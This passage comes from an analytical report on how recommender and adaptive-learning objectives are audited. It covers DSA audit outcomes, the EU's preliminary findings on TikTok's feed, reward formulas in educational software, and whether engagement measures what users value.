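Auditors mostly checked procedure when they reviewed risk assessments. EY inspected the scoring criteria and thresholds that YouTube used to rate its risks, but Holznagel found no sign that EY had questioned those criteria or rated the risks itself. EY's agreement with Meta also left the interpretation of ambiguous legal terms to Meta, which makes the audit close to a check of whether Meta follows its own reading of the law.

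How an auditor interprets a legal requirement can decide the result of the audit. The DSA requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommender option that is not based on profiling. According to Holznagel, campaigners had complained that this option was "non-sticky" on Facebook and Instagram, meaning it did not stay selected. EY did not mention the problem, perhaps because it had never worked out what an effective choice would require.

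Auditors also skipped some duties entirely. In the first round, they issued "disclaimers of opinion" on risk assessment and mitigation for four platforms, including Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, because the Commission was already investigating them. A disclaimer means that the auditor reaches no conclusion. The European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, Deloitte and KPMG, had recommended disclaimers in many such cases, arguing that the Commission might hold evidence that the auditors had not seen. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects that auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. Their caution is understandable, but auditors can state what evidence they relied on, and Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that explicitly allows them to skip a duty. Disclaimers leave the public without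 an audit conclusion on the issues that worry regulators most.

The Commission was also investigating X, but FTI Consulting, which audited X, still gave negative opinions on how the company assessed and reduced its risks. FTI found gaps, for example, in how X had examined the influence of its recommender. X declined to carry out the recommendations on risk, citing the investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. But even FTI mainly criticized missing procedures and evidence, so X might have passed with better documentation and no change to its ranking.

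### Did the second round improve?

The second round of audits came out in late November and early December 2025. KPMG (2026) compared the opinions with those of the first round.

| Opinion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG, itself a DSA auditor, describes the figures as a steady improvement in outcomes. The platforms may well have fixed some problems, but the figures can also improve without any change in a platform's behaviour. X replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, and BDO gave no conclusions where the Commission was investigating X, which lowers the share of negative opinions if the previous opinion was negative. Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors, according to Albert.

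The risk assessments became easier to read but not much more informative. ECNL (2026), a European non-profit law centre, found that later reports were better structured but still lacked the detail to answer central questions about fundamental rights, despite running to over 100 pages each. Liberties and EPD, two European civil society groups, found no baseline figures, amplification rates or comparisons with what would have happened otherwise, though they looked for all three. They call recommenders "the least assessable structural component of systemic risk". Without such figures, an outsider cannot tell whether a safeguard works, let alone what the ranking formula rewards.

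If the third round of audits follows the timing of the first two, it should appear around the end of 2026. Reporting how much each user control changes the feed, and for how long, would show progress better than a change in the share of positive opinions, which would be a poor test.

### The Commission's findings against TikTok

The Commission can investigate platforms directly, and in 2026 it examined one of the subjects that TikTok's first auditors had skipped. It issued preliminary findings on TikTok's addictive design in February, on the protection of minors in July, and on TikTok's recommender in November.

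In its preliminary findings in February, the European Commission treats the recommender as one of several features that keep people scrolling, along with infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm its users and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission also found that TikTok's screen-time tools were easy to dismiss and that its parental controls required extra time and skill from parents.

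The European Commission's November findings, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, describe a "rabbit hole effect", in which the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about topics such as sadness, isolation or body image. Officials chose to study videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules because they were concerned with harm caused by repetition.

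Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the press release as saying that when a user repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, the system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest". According to the release, the algorithm also puts viewing time ahead of a user's choice to see less of something, so tapping "not interested" may not be enough to change the feed.

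| | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Features that encourage compulsive use | Repeated recommendation of similar videos |
| Role of the recommender | One addictive feature among several | The main cause of the risk |
| Alleged fault in risk assessment | Ignored signs of compulsive use | Did not properly assess how the feed leads people into rabbit holes |
| Alleged fault in mitigation | Weak screen-time tools and parental controls | Weak measures to vary the feed, and weak user controls |
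| Changes sought | Switch off infinite scroll over time, add effective screen-time breaks, adapt the recommender | Stop using viewing time to recommend videos, rely more on explicit preferences, improve controls, test the algorithm regularly |

TikTok rejects both sets of findings. In February, a spokesperson called the Commission's depiction of the platform "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In November, the company called the new findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*).

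By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced a final decision on either set. TikTok can examine the investigation file and reply in writing before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### What TikTok's own assessment measured

In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk assessment, which has a section on what the company calls "Concentrated Content". In that section, TikTok acknowledges that recommendations based on past engagement can narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing can harm well-being even if each video follows the rules.

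TikTok rated the risk as part of a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also covers extended use, social comparison and, for minors, dangerous challenges. It rated the category's severity as medium-high and its probability as likely, and put the risk remaining after safeguards at medium. A reader can't tell how much of that rating is due to the recommender.

The lower rating was based partly on the number of videos TikTok had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But TikTok's main safeguard against rabbit holes, which it calls dispersion, spaces out similar videos that do not break the rules. Even if TikTok removed twice as many forbidden videos, a user could still get five permitted videos about extreme dieting in a row. Isola also notes that TikTok does not say how much repetition it tolerates, and that it measures its user tools by how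 many people use them rather than by their effects.

Better evidence may exist inside the company. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) recounts a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review. According to the review, TikTok kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing that group with other users could show how well the changes work. An auditor under Article 37 has a right to relevant data and could ask for the data on both groups.

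### Judging effects without knowing the objective

The Commission obtained internal documents and data from TikTok, and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and system designers. One official told reporters that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm", which is plausible for the question the Commission was asking. If a user watches a few sad videos and then gets hundreds more, and TikTok's tools do not interrupt the sequence, the feed can create the risk whether its formula rewards watch time, likes or some hidden measure of satisfaction. The Commission would still have to show that such sequences harm people, which is partly why it brought in psychologists.

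An investigation of effects is harder to evade than a review of documents. An operator is responsible for reducing even harm it did not intend, and it can't defend a harmful pattern by pointing to a well-meant objective. But a harmful effect is much weaker evidence of what the objective is. Suppose the "not interested" button stops working after a week. The ranking may give viewing time too much weight, as the Commission believes, but the button's effect might also be set to expire or apply only to videos with the same label. The Commission may have documents that show which explanation is right, but it keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, and outsiders cannot yet check its reasoning.

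If TikTok agreed to stop using viewing time, someone would have to examine the system's objective to verify that it had. Setting the weight on viewing time to zero would not be enough if the ranking model still received past viewing times as an input, or learned from labels that counted a finished video as a success. TikTok could also still use time spent to decide which changes to launch. The Commission would need production settings, training labels and experiment records to rule out these possibilities. It could also rerun its tests to find out whether the rabbit holes had gone, which matters more to users, but that would not establish whether TikTok had kept its promise.

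A proposed EU law raises the same problem. The KIDS Act, which the Commission introduced in September 2026, would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Martin reports that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. Suppose a platform scored videos by predicted minutes watched, plus 0.001 times the predicted chance that a child would call the video worthwhile. The formula would no longer rely solely on engagement, but a list of its signals without their weights would not show that the second term could add at most 0.001 to a score, the same as 0.06 seconds of viewing.

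## How can the objective of an adaptive learning system be tested?

Auditors of educational software have an advantage over auditors of feeds because a teacher can measure what students know with an exam that plays no part in how the software picks exercises. The software can only estimate what they know. Auditors can compare its estimates with the exam results to test whether the quantity it maximises tracks what students learn.

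The practice software from CK-12, the American non-profit mentioned earlier, is a good first case because its developers published their formula, the alternatives they tried and the results.

### How CK-12 chose its reward

CK-12's designers told Schmucker and colleagues that they mainly wanted to increase students' knowledge and engagement. The software can observe neither. The researchers and subject experts therefore listed seven measures that they could compute from its records, including whether students finished the session, how fast they answered and how confident they said they felt. They combined two of the seven into a reward for choosing which help to show after a wrong answer:

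R = 0.4 × (correct on second attempt) + 0.6 × (estimated ability)

The first term is 1 if the student gets the question right after seeing the help, and 0 otherwise. It favours help that keeps students engaged by getting them past the current question. The second term estimates the student's ability from their first answer to each question in the session, so it favours help that also carries over to other questions. One term can be high when the other is low. Second-attempt success had a correlation of 0.27 with estimated ability and only 0.04 with getting the next question right.

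For several months in 2022 and 2023, the software chose help at random so that the researchers could measure the effect of each piece. About a million students in six science courses saw help more than 23.8 million times. This was enough data to evaluate 43,355 different pieces of help for 10,210 questions. The researchers left out sessions in which a student answered fewer than five questions, so that early dropouts would not distort the estimates. The reward therefore does not account for students who gave up early, even though engagement was one of the designers' two aims.

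The researchers then tried different weights on 178 biology questions where the choice of help detectably affected ability. They trained 11 policies for choosing help, varying the weight on the second attempt from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The table shows the two ends of the resulting trade-off curve, the chosen mix, and random help.

| What the policy maximises | Second attempts correct | Estimated ability |
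|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random help) | 50.1% | 0.146 |
| Second attempt only | 67.2% | 0.250 |
| Ability only | 60.6% | 0.332 |
| Weights of 0.4 and 0.6 | 63.7% | 0.332 |

The mix did as well on ability as the policy that maximised ability alone, and students got more second attempts right under it, so there was little reason to maximise ability alone. Choosing between the mix and the second-attempt policy is harder, because it depends on whether 0.082 of ability is worth more than 3.5 percentage points of second-attempt success. The researchers and subject experts picked a weight of 0.4 because it improved both measures substantially, but nearby weights probably did too.

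A measure's influence depends on its scale as well as its weight, so a weight of 0.6 does not give ability 60% of the influence. On the average biology question, the best and worst help differ by 0.230 in second-attempt success and by 0.302 in ability. After weighting, these gaps are about 0.09 and 0.18, which gives ability roughly twice the influence. However, chance probably inflates the ability gap more than the gap in second-attempt success.

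### One question about membrane proteins

One of the biology questions is about proteins in cell membranes. Students who got it wrong saw one of five things:

| Help shown | Students' second attempts correct | Estimated ability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint 1: the prefix "mono-" means single or alone | 0.693 | 0.195 | 0.394 |
| Paragraph from the lesson | 0.774 | 0.088 | 0.363 |
| No help | 0.313 | −0.167 | 0.025 |
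| Hint 2: the meaning of "integral" | 0.255 | −0.219 | −0.029 |
| Definitions of "cytoplasm" and "protein" | 0.259 | −0.228 | −0.033 |

Subject experts wrote all four pieces of help, but two scored worse than showing no help. The other two, a paragraph and Hint 1, had similar scores. More students answered the question correctly after seeing the paragraph, which explains that one type of protein attaches to the membrane from only one side and so probably comes close to stating the answer. Hint 1 gives away less, and students who saw it ended the session with a higher ability estimate.

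Which of them is best depends on w, the weight on the second attempt. Hint 1 scores 0.693w + 0.195(1 − w) and the paragraph scores 0.774w + 0.088(1 − w). The two scores are equal when w is 0.107 / 0.188, or about 0.57. At CK-12's weight of 0.4, hint 1 is best, and above 0.57 the paragraph is best.

However, the data are too imprecise to settle the choice. Each ability estimate has a margin of error of 0.121, so hint 1's could be from 0.074 to 0.316 and the paragraph's from −0.033 to 0.209. The difference between them is 0.107, with a margin of about 0.17, so the true difference could be zero. In that case, the paragraph would be the better choice at every weight above 0. The paragraph's lead on second attempts is much more certain, because those margins are only about 0.03.

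CK-12's training procedure tests whether the help with the highest reward has a significantly higher reward than the help with the highest second-attempt success. If it doesn't, the software uses second-attempt success as the objective for that question. Based on the published figures, hint 1 would fail this test, so the software would show the paragraph. An auditor who had read only the formula would have wrongly predicted hint 1.

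The same thing probably happens on most questions. Across the six courses, the researchers detected differences between pieces of help in their effect on ability for about 11% of questions, and in their effect on second-attempt success for 70.5%. The implemented objective is therefore closer to second-attempt success than the formula suggests. On average, this seems to make little difference to students' ability. Over 1,336 biology questions, policies trained with this rule reached an ability of 0.104 when optimized for the reward and 0.101 when optimized for second-attempt success, compared with 0.058 for random help. But documentation of the objective should still include the rule as well as the weights.

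### What the live trial measured

Schmucker and colleagues then tested the trained policy in over 166,000 live practice sessions, about half of which showed randomly chosen help instead. The trained policy did better on average than random help in all six courses. In biology, the share of second attempts that were correct rose from 58.5% to 68.3%, estimated ability rose from 0.866 to 1.013, and the share of sessions that students completed rose from 67.6% to 71.2%. The gains were smallest in physics, where completion went from 47.5% to 48.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

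Random help is a weak baseline, because it includes hints that are worse than no help. In an offline comparison, the policy also beat a rule of always showing a paragraph, but by a smaller margin. The trial did not compare the policy with a teacher's choices.

A bigger limitation is that every outcome came from the practice sessions, and two of them were also terms in the reward. The ability estimate is the better of those two because it uses only first answers, which students give before the software shows them help for that question. But the help paragraph for one question may contain the answer to another question that comes five minutes later. A student who remembers it that long will get a higher ability estimate, even if they forget it by the next week. The trial is good evidence that the software improves what its reward measures, but weaker evidence that students know more science.

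The researchers also tested whether choosing help for each student worked better than giving all students the help that was best overall. They tested about 7,500 pieces of help, using details such as ability and response time. Personalisation significantly improved second-attempt success for three of them and estimated ability for one. Most of the questions test recall, and personalisation may matter more for harder material. Still, if a company advertised personalised hints based on such a system, an auditor could test that claim and might well refute it.

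### Rewarding the right difficulty

Some designers reward their software for setting exercises at a suitable level, and leave learning out of the formula. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, describe a program that teaches the programming language Python this way. It estimates how many serious attempts a student would need to solve a standard problem. A language model counts the attempts and ignores those that only fix a typo or the formatting. The program then computes

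N = (attempts needed now − attempts needed at best) / (attempts needed at first − attempts needed at best)

N starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the student approaches their personal best. The program should set easy problems while N is above 0.6, then move up one level each time N falls to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. It earns a reward of 1 for choosing the right level, minus 0.25 for each level it is off. For example, a student who needed 5 attempts at first, needs 2.2 now and will need 1 at their best has an N of 0.3. A hard problem then earns 1, a very hard one 0.75 and an easy one 0.5.

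The researchers set these thresholds by hand after a small pilot study. They considered rewarding mastery directly, but thought this would miss whether students were engaged and found the problems challenging. An auditor could confirm that the program always sets the prescribed level, but this would not show whether 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 are good thresholds.

Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, need no hand-set thresholds. They reward the hardest exercise that a student can still solve. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a right answer earns b − b_min, where b is the exercise's difficulty and b_min is the difficulty of the easiest exercise available. The expected reward is

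(b − b_min) × P(correct)

The ideal difficulty in this formula depends on b_min, the difficulty of the easiest exercise. In the paper's dataset from Pix, a French service that teaches digital skills, b_min is −4.75. Under the simple item response model described earlier, the best exercise for an average student there has a difficulty of about −1.0, and the student would get it right 73% of the time. In a dataset from ASSISTments, an American mathematics platform, b_min is −1.76, and the formula gives the average student exercises they would get right only 47% of the time. Adding one very easy exercise to the collection could therefore make the software set easier work for everybody.

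Girard and colleagues state that their reward does not directly measure learning gains. They never tried their policies on students, but reweighted records of past answers to estimate how much reward a new policy would have earned. The estimated improvements reached 38.9% at Pix.

Their results show that an audit can approve a change for the worse if it uses the developer's own model of students. In an older ASSISTments dataset, they evaluated the policy that should be best according to the item response model. When they used the same model to evaluate the policy, it scored 0.787, compared with 0.651 for the existing system. When they used recorded answers instead, it scored 0.537, compared with 0.641. The model was badly calibrated on this dataset and predicted that students would succeed on hard exercises when they did not.

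An auditor with a system's logs could also test a claim that it adapts to each student. At Pix, the estimated reward from assigned exercises nearly doubled over 30 rounds, from 1.064 to 1.981, as the system moved students on to harder work. In the older ASSISTments data, the estimated reward rose only from 0.584 to 0.636, and weak and strong students got exercises of similar difficulty.

### Allowing for dropout

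A reward for learning can overlook the fact that students may leave. Zhai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education*, address this in a program for learning English vocabulary. It earns a reward when a learner acquires a word and when a review makes the memory last longer. Systems of this kind usually multiply future rewards by a fixed number such as 0.99. Zhai and colleagues replace that number with the estimated probability that the learner will continue:

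value = reward now + P(learner continues) × expected future value

Suppose the rest of a course is worth 10. A hard new word adds 0.8 now and leaves a 90% chance that the learner continues, while a review adds 0.3 and leaves a 98% chance. If the value of the rest of the course is multiplied by a fixed 0.99, the new word scores higher, at 10.7 to 10.2. If it is multiplied by the chance of continuing instead, the review scores higher, at 10.1 to 9.8. Engagement matters in this second formula only because learners who stay can learn more later, unlike in a feed whose operator counts minutes watched as success.

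The reported gains are large. With the new method, 31.1% of learners completed a 28-day course, compared with 11.2% for the best rival method, and exam scores were 55.9% against 22.4%. But the learners were simulated, in a simulation the researchers built from 23 million real study records. They used different learners' records for training and testing, but the simulation still generated exam answers from the same theory of memory that the reward uses, so the exam would not show whether that theory is wrong about real people.

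A system may also have no fixed objective. In *A Personalized and Adaptive Intelligent Tutoring System for Psychomotor Learning*, Yuh and Jain (2026) taught 40 people to land a simulated drone. The software used a reward with separate weights for suitable confidence, suitable workload and progress in skill, and it changed these weights for each person during training. Learners whose weights changed more tended to finish with higher scores, although this does not show that the changes caused the scores. An auditor of such a system would need the rule that updates the weights and a log of every learner's weights.

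### The Taipei exam

The evidence for the Python program is stronger than for the other difficulty-based and dropout-aware rewards, because its developers tested it with an exam outside the software. Chung and colleagues ran a five-month course at ten high schools in Taipei in 2025 and randomly assigned each student to the adaptive program or to a fixed sequence from easy to hard. Both groups had the same lessons and the same AI chatbot for questions. At the end, students took a written exam in person without digital devices, and outside graders marked it.

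Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with the adaptive program scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 56th percentile. The researchers equate this to six to nine months of schooling, but that conversion depends heavily on which country's yearly progress they use. The margin of error is about 0.13, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice as large. Of the 1,047 students who enrolled, the researchers excluded those who dropped out, were flagged for cheating or took a version that was not comparable. They found no significant difference in dropout between the groups.

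The reward contained no exam scores, so the software could raise them only by changing what students practised. That makes the result much better evidence of learning than a rise in the reward would be. However, the trial compared the whole program with a fixed sequence. It did not test other thresholds, so nobody knows whether 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 are the best choices.

The researchers also asked why the adaptive program worked. They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Time spent on the platform accounted for an estimated 0.185 standard deviations of the effect. In a separate analysis, the number of attempts accounted for an estimated 0.149. The remaining effect was close to zero in both cases. Students in the two groups completed almost the same number of problems, so those with the adaptive program seem to have benefited from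 working longer on each one.

This suggests that engagement can lead to learning, but it doesn't justify making time or attempts the objective. The researchers did not randomly assign engagement, and they warn that something else may have increased both engagement and exam scores. Problem difficulty could have done so, since the adaptive group got harder problems on average. The researchers argue that harder problems alone can't explain the gain, but their evidence is a regression on 28 observations from the pilot study. A program that maximised time could also do so by setting confusing problems.

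### Points and streaks

Many learning apps also give the learner something to maximise. They award points for finished lessons, rank users on leaderboards and count streaks of consecutive days of use. These rewards can bring people back to practise, but the most efficient way to earn them may not be the best way to learn. Suppose an app gives 10 points per lesson, and a learner can repeat an old lesson in two minutes or finish a new one in six. Repeating old lessons earns 5 points a minute, three times the rate for new ones.

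Hadi Mogavi, Haq and colleagues (2022), in *When Gamification Spoils Your Learning*, studied this problem in the language app Duolingo. They analysed 357 forum posts and more than 30,000 comments spanning nine years, and interviewed 15 users. Some users had become so focused on points and rankings that they were distracted from learning the language. The researchers attribute this partly to users' own competitiveness and playfulness, and partly to pressure from the app's design and from other users.

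The study cannot show how common the problem is, because the researchers searched the forum for words such as "cheat" and "harmful" and interviewed only people who said they had misused the app's rewards. They also cite research in which game elements improved students' performance. An auditor could measure the effect of streaks more clearly by giving some users a version without them and testing everyone's language skills a few months later. Without such a test, a long average streak shows only that people open the app, perhaps for a minute a day to keep the streak going.

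### Do knowledge estimates serve slower learners equally?

A system with a good objective can still fail some students if it estimates their knowledge less accurately than other students'. *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla, 2022) defines a tutoring system as equitable if it teaches every student all the skills in the shortest time possible for that student. No real system can achieve this, because it would have to know from the start how each student learns, but the definition makes it possible to compare systems.

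Bayesian knowledge tracing is often inaccurate because it uses the same parameter values for every student. The table extends the earlier example with two invented students for whom the software's values are wrong. It shows the true probability that each student knows the skill after a run of correct answers. The chances of a slip and a lucky guess stay at 0.10 and 0.20.

| Student | Knows it at the start | Learns it at each step | After one correct answer | After two | After three |
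|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the software assumes | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.775 | 0.945 | 0.989 |
| Slower | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.347 | 0.711 | 0.919 |
| Faster | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.939 | 0.990 | 0.998 |

With a mastery threshold of 0.90, the software moves all three students on after two correct answers. The slower student then has a 29% chance of not knowing the skill, while the faster student could have moved on one question earlier. Raising the threshold to 0.95 adds another question for everyone and still leaves the slower student with an 8% chance of not knowing it.

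Tschiatschek and colleagues propose a version that considers several possible learning speeds and infers the most likely one from a student's answers. They also warn against relying on prediction scores. A model can predict the answers of slow and fast learners equally well by a standard measure and still lead to unfair tutoring, because the harm depends on when the software ends practice.

The same mastery threshold means different things in different models. *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (Meng, Zhang and Lin, 2026) applied 12 thresholds to six models, using records from four public datasets. In the ASSISTments data, a threshold of 0.80 would have let students advance in 88.9% of cases under Bayesian knowledge tracing, but in only 11.3% under a neural network. Bayesian knowledge tracing estimates the probability that the student knows the skill, while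 the neural network estimates the probability that the next answer will be right. If the chance of a slip is 0.10, even a student who certainly knows the skill has only a 90% chance of answering correctly, which is below a threshold of 0.95. A company that replaced Bayesian knowledge tracing with a neural network and kept that threshold could therefore leave most students practising indefinitely.

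Stricter thresholds did not reliably narrow the gap in later performance between weaker and stronger students, and they could hold weaker students back. In the most extreme case, students with strong earlier results advanced 3.26 times as often as those with weak ones. This difference is not necessarily unfair, since weaker students may really know less. To find out, auditors would need to compare how students from both groups performed after advancing. Meng and colleagues could only replay old records, so they don't know how students would have done if the software had moved them on.

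### Testing outside the reward

For CK-12, the most useful next step would be an exam like the one in Taipei. It would need only a small fraction of the roughly 68,000 students who took part in CK-12's live trial. By the usual formula, detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations with 80% probability takes about 700 students in each group. If the system weighted the second attempt differently for each group, the exam could also show which weight leads to the most learning. People could still disagree about whether to accept less learning to make practice less frustrating, but they would know how much learning would be lost.

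Students should take the exam twice, the second time some weeks after practice ends. In the vocabulary program's model of memory, the chance of remembering something after t days is 2^(−t/h), where h is the number of days until that chance falls to half. Suppose one way of teaching gives an h of 7 and another gives an h of 21. Students would do equally well on a test right after the lesson, but three weeks later they would remember 12.5% of the material with the first method and 50% with the second. The Taipei exam covered some material that students had practised months earlier, but it did not test what they remembered after the course ended. Meng and colleagues describe a randomised study of the tutoring program ALEKS by Matayoshi and colleagues (2025), in which a stricter mastery rule modestly improved retention, though the effect varied between students and subjects. A developer who defends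 a threshold of 0.95 by claiming that students forget less should be able to produce this kind of evidence.

Auditors should also break the results down by how much students knew at the start. In Taipei, beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained 0.008. A school whose students mostly had experience could not have learned this from the average. But the p-values for the two groups imply a margin of error of about 0.27 on the difference between them, which is larger than the difference itself, so the trial is not firm evidence that beginners benefit more. Comparing the effect in two halves of a sample generally takes about four times as many students as measuring the overall effect with the same precision. Auditors should choose the groups in advance. They should also count students who quit, because a program can raise its average score by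 losing the students who struggle.

Few schools are large enough to run such a test alone, and developers rarely have exam results. The AI Act will require developers to document what covered software optimises for, but checking whether students learn more as a result will require both the developer's logs and exam records from many schools.

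## Is engagement a sound measure of what users value?

Social media feeds have no equivalent of the Taipei exam, so operators rely mostly on what people click, watch and share. In 2020, when Partnership on AI brought researchers and platform staff together, engagement was the dominant basis for recommendations in practice, even at public-interest news organisations such as the BBC.

### The argument from choice

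The usual defence of engagement borrows an idea from economics. Economists cannot directly measure the satisfaction that people get from goods, so in 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to infer people's preferences from what they buy. What a person seems to want, judging by their actions, is a *revealed preference*. What they say they want when someone asks is a *stated preference*. Applied to a feed, the argument runs as follows:

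1. People choose what they value.
2. A platform can observe what they choose.
3. A model that predicts people's choices therefore predicts what they value.
4. A feed that ranks posts by predicted choices gives people more of what they value.

Measuring what users value by their engagement is appealing partly because nobody has to decide for them what is worth watching. The measure is also often accurate. Someone who finishes a gardening video and looks for another probably likes gardening videos.

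But people sometimes choose things they don't value. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will take it away. The host would not discover this by predicting more accurately how many crisps the guest will eat. The cost label in the American health algorithm had a similar fault.

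### A user in two minds

Kleinberg and colleagues turn this example into a model of a user with impulsive and reflective preferences. If an item appeals to the user's impulses, the user moves straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, the user stops to think about whether to stay. Reflection also governs whether the user opens the app at all. The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the user on reflection, while they still want more.
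- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the same time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the user still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to see another, which the researchers call "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. At first the user wants to be there and gains v − W per item, for an average of 1/(1 − q) items. Then the user has had enough, but impulse keeps them scrolling for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs them W. This gives

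items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

gain per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected gain is negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. The table shows the effect of changing only moreishness, with invented values of v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | User's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
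| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

An operator who saw only the middle column would think the feed was improving until the user abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with no gain. Return visits are a better sign than long visits, because they show that the user expects some gain. But the user in the table still comes back after the gain has fallen from 10 to 1, so high retention doesn't show that the gain is large.

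Longer visits can also mean the user is better off. If p is 0 and q rises to 8/9, the user again sees nine items per visit, but now wants all of them and gains 18 instead of 6. The operator can't distinguish these cases by the length of the visit.

Moreishness is not always bad, since lively posts may be more enjoyable as well as harder to put down. Suppose that v = 3 + p. The user's gain then peaks at 11.5, when p is about 0.55 and the user views roughly six items. Engagement peaks at almost 20 items, when p is about 0.94 and the user gains nothing. An operator who kept raising p to maximise engagement would therefore help the user at first, but would go far past the point where the user gains most.

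Engagement can mislead even without any impulsive use, if some content takes longer to give people what they came for. With p at 0, a short repair video might have v = 5 and q = 0.5, so the user watches two items and gains 8. A drawn-out series on the same repair might have v = 2 and q = 0.8, so the user watches five items but gains only 5.

The model also identifies conditions under which engagement is a fair proxy. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, a feed that maximises engagement costs the user at most

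2βT + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

Here α is the highest moreishness of any content, every v is within β of v₀, and T is the number of items per visit with the content that is best for the user. With α = 0.05, β = 0.1, v₀ = 3 and T = 5, the loss is at most about 1.2, out of a gain of around 10.

An operator could survey users to find out whether its content meets these conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how satisfied they are after visits of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but moreish. The operator could also ask users how long they want to spend and compare their answers with how long they stay. For example, the user in the third row of the table wants five items but sees nine. An auditor with access to users could run either survey without knowing the ranking formula.

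The model's user probably forecasts better than real people do. That user stops visiting as soon as visits become a net loss, but real people may not. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), which Partnership on AI summarises, Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks and found slight increases in well-being. If those people had foreseen this, some might have left without being paid, though others may have stayed because their friends were there.

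### Missing alternatives and other people

High engagement can mean that a feed is good or that the user has little else to do, because a platform observes choices only among the options people have. In the model, W does not appear in the formula for items per visit, so the length of a visit does not indicate how good the user's alternatives are. With p and q both at 0.8, a user whose alternative is worth 1 stops visiting when v falls below 1.8, while a user whose alternative is worth 0.5, perhaps because they are alone on a night shift, keeps visiting until v falls below 0.9. As long as they keep visiting, both see an average of nine items per visit.

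The same problem arises inside the feed when the system never shows a user something they would love, such as local theatre reviews. The user can't click on them, so a model trained on that user's clicks has no record of the interest. Operators can reduce this problem by occasionally showing unfamiliar items, as in the "preference learning" objective in Franck and Peitz's list, but they can test only a tiny share of what exists.

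Engagement also leaves out people who are not using the feed. Suppose a thousand people read and share a false rumour about a restaurant's kitchen. The platform records their interest but not the customers the owner loses. Better information about the readers' preferences would not fix this, because they might enjoy the rumour just as much on reflection. An operator that cares about the owner has to add a term to the formula, such as a penalty for likely falsehoods, and decide how much weight to give it.

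### What can be said for engagement

The main alternative to observing people's behavior is asking them what they value, but people don't open an app to fill in surveys, and the more surveys they get, the less they answer. Those who do answer may differ from those who don't. Buttons such as "see less often" also produce little data. Platform staff at the Partnership on AI workshop said that only one or two percent of users adjusted a control. A ranking model needs an enormous number of examples, and engagement supplies them with almost no extra effort.

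Economists have often trusted revealed preferences more than stated ones, because what people say may not predict what they do, and people may give the answer they think a researcher wants. Someone might say in a survey that they want documentaries and then spend a happy evening watching football. The survey answer isn't obviously the more truthful one.

Engagement could be a sound measure even if some clicks don't reflect what users value, as long as the errors are mostly random, because a platform with millions of clicks can average them out. Errors that consistently favour one kind of content don't average out, and more data would only make the system better at promoting that content. Researchers looked for such errors on Twitter in 2023.

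### Twitter's feed in February 2023

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited Twitter's feed, before it became X, with 806 American users between 11 and 27 February 2023. Participants used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension hid the page while it collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each participant. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed.

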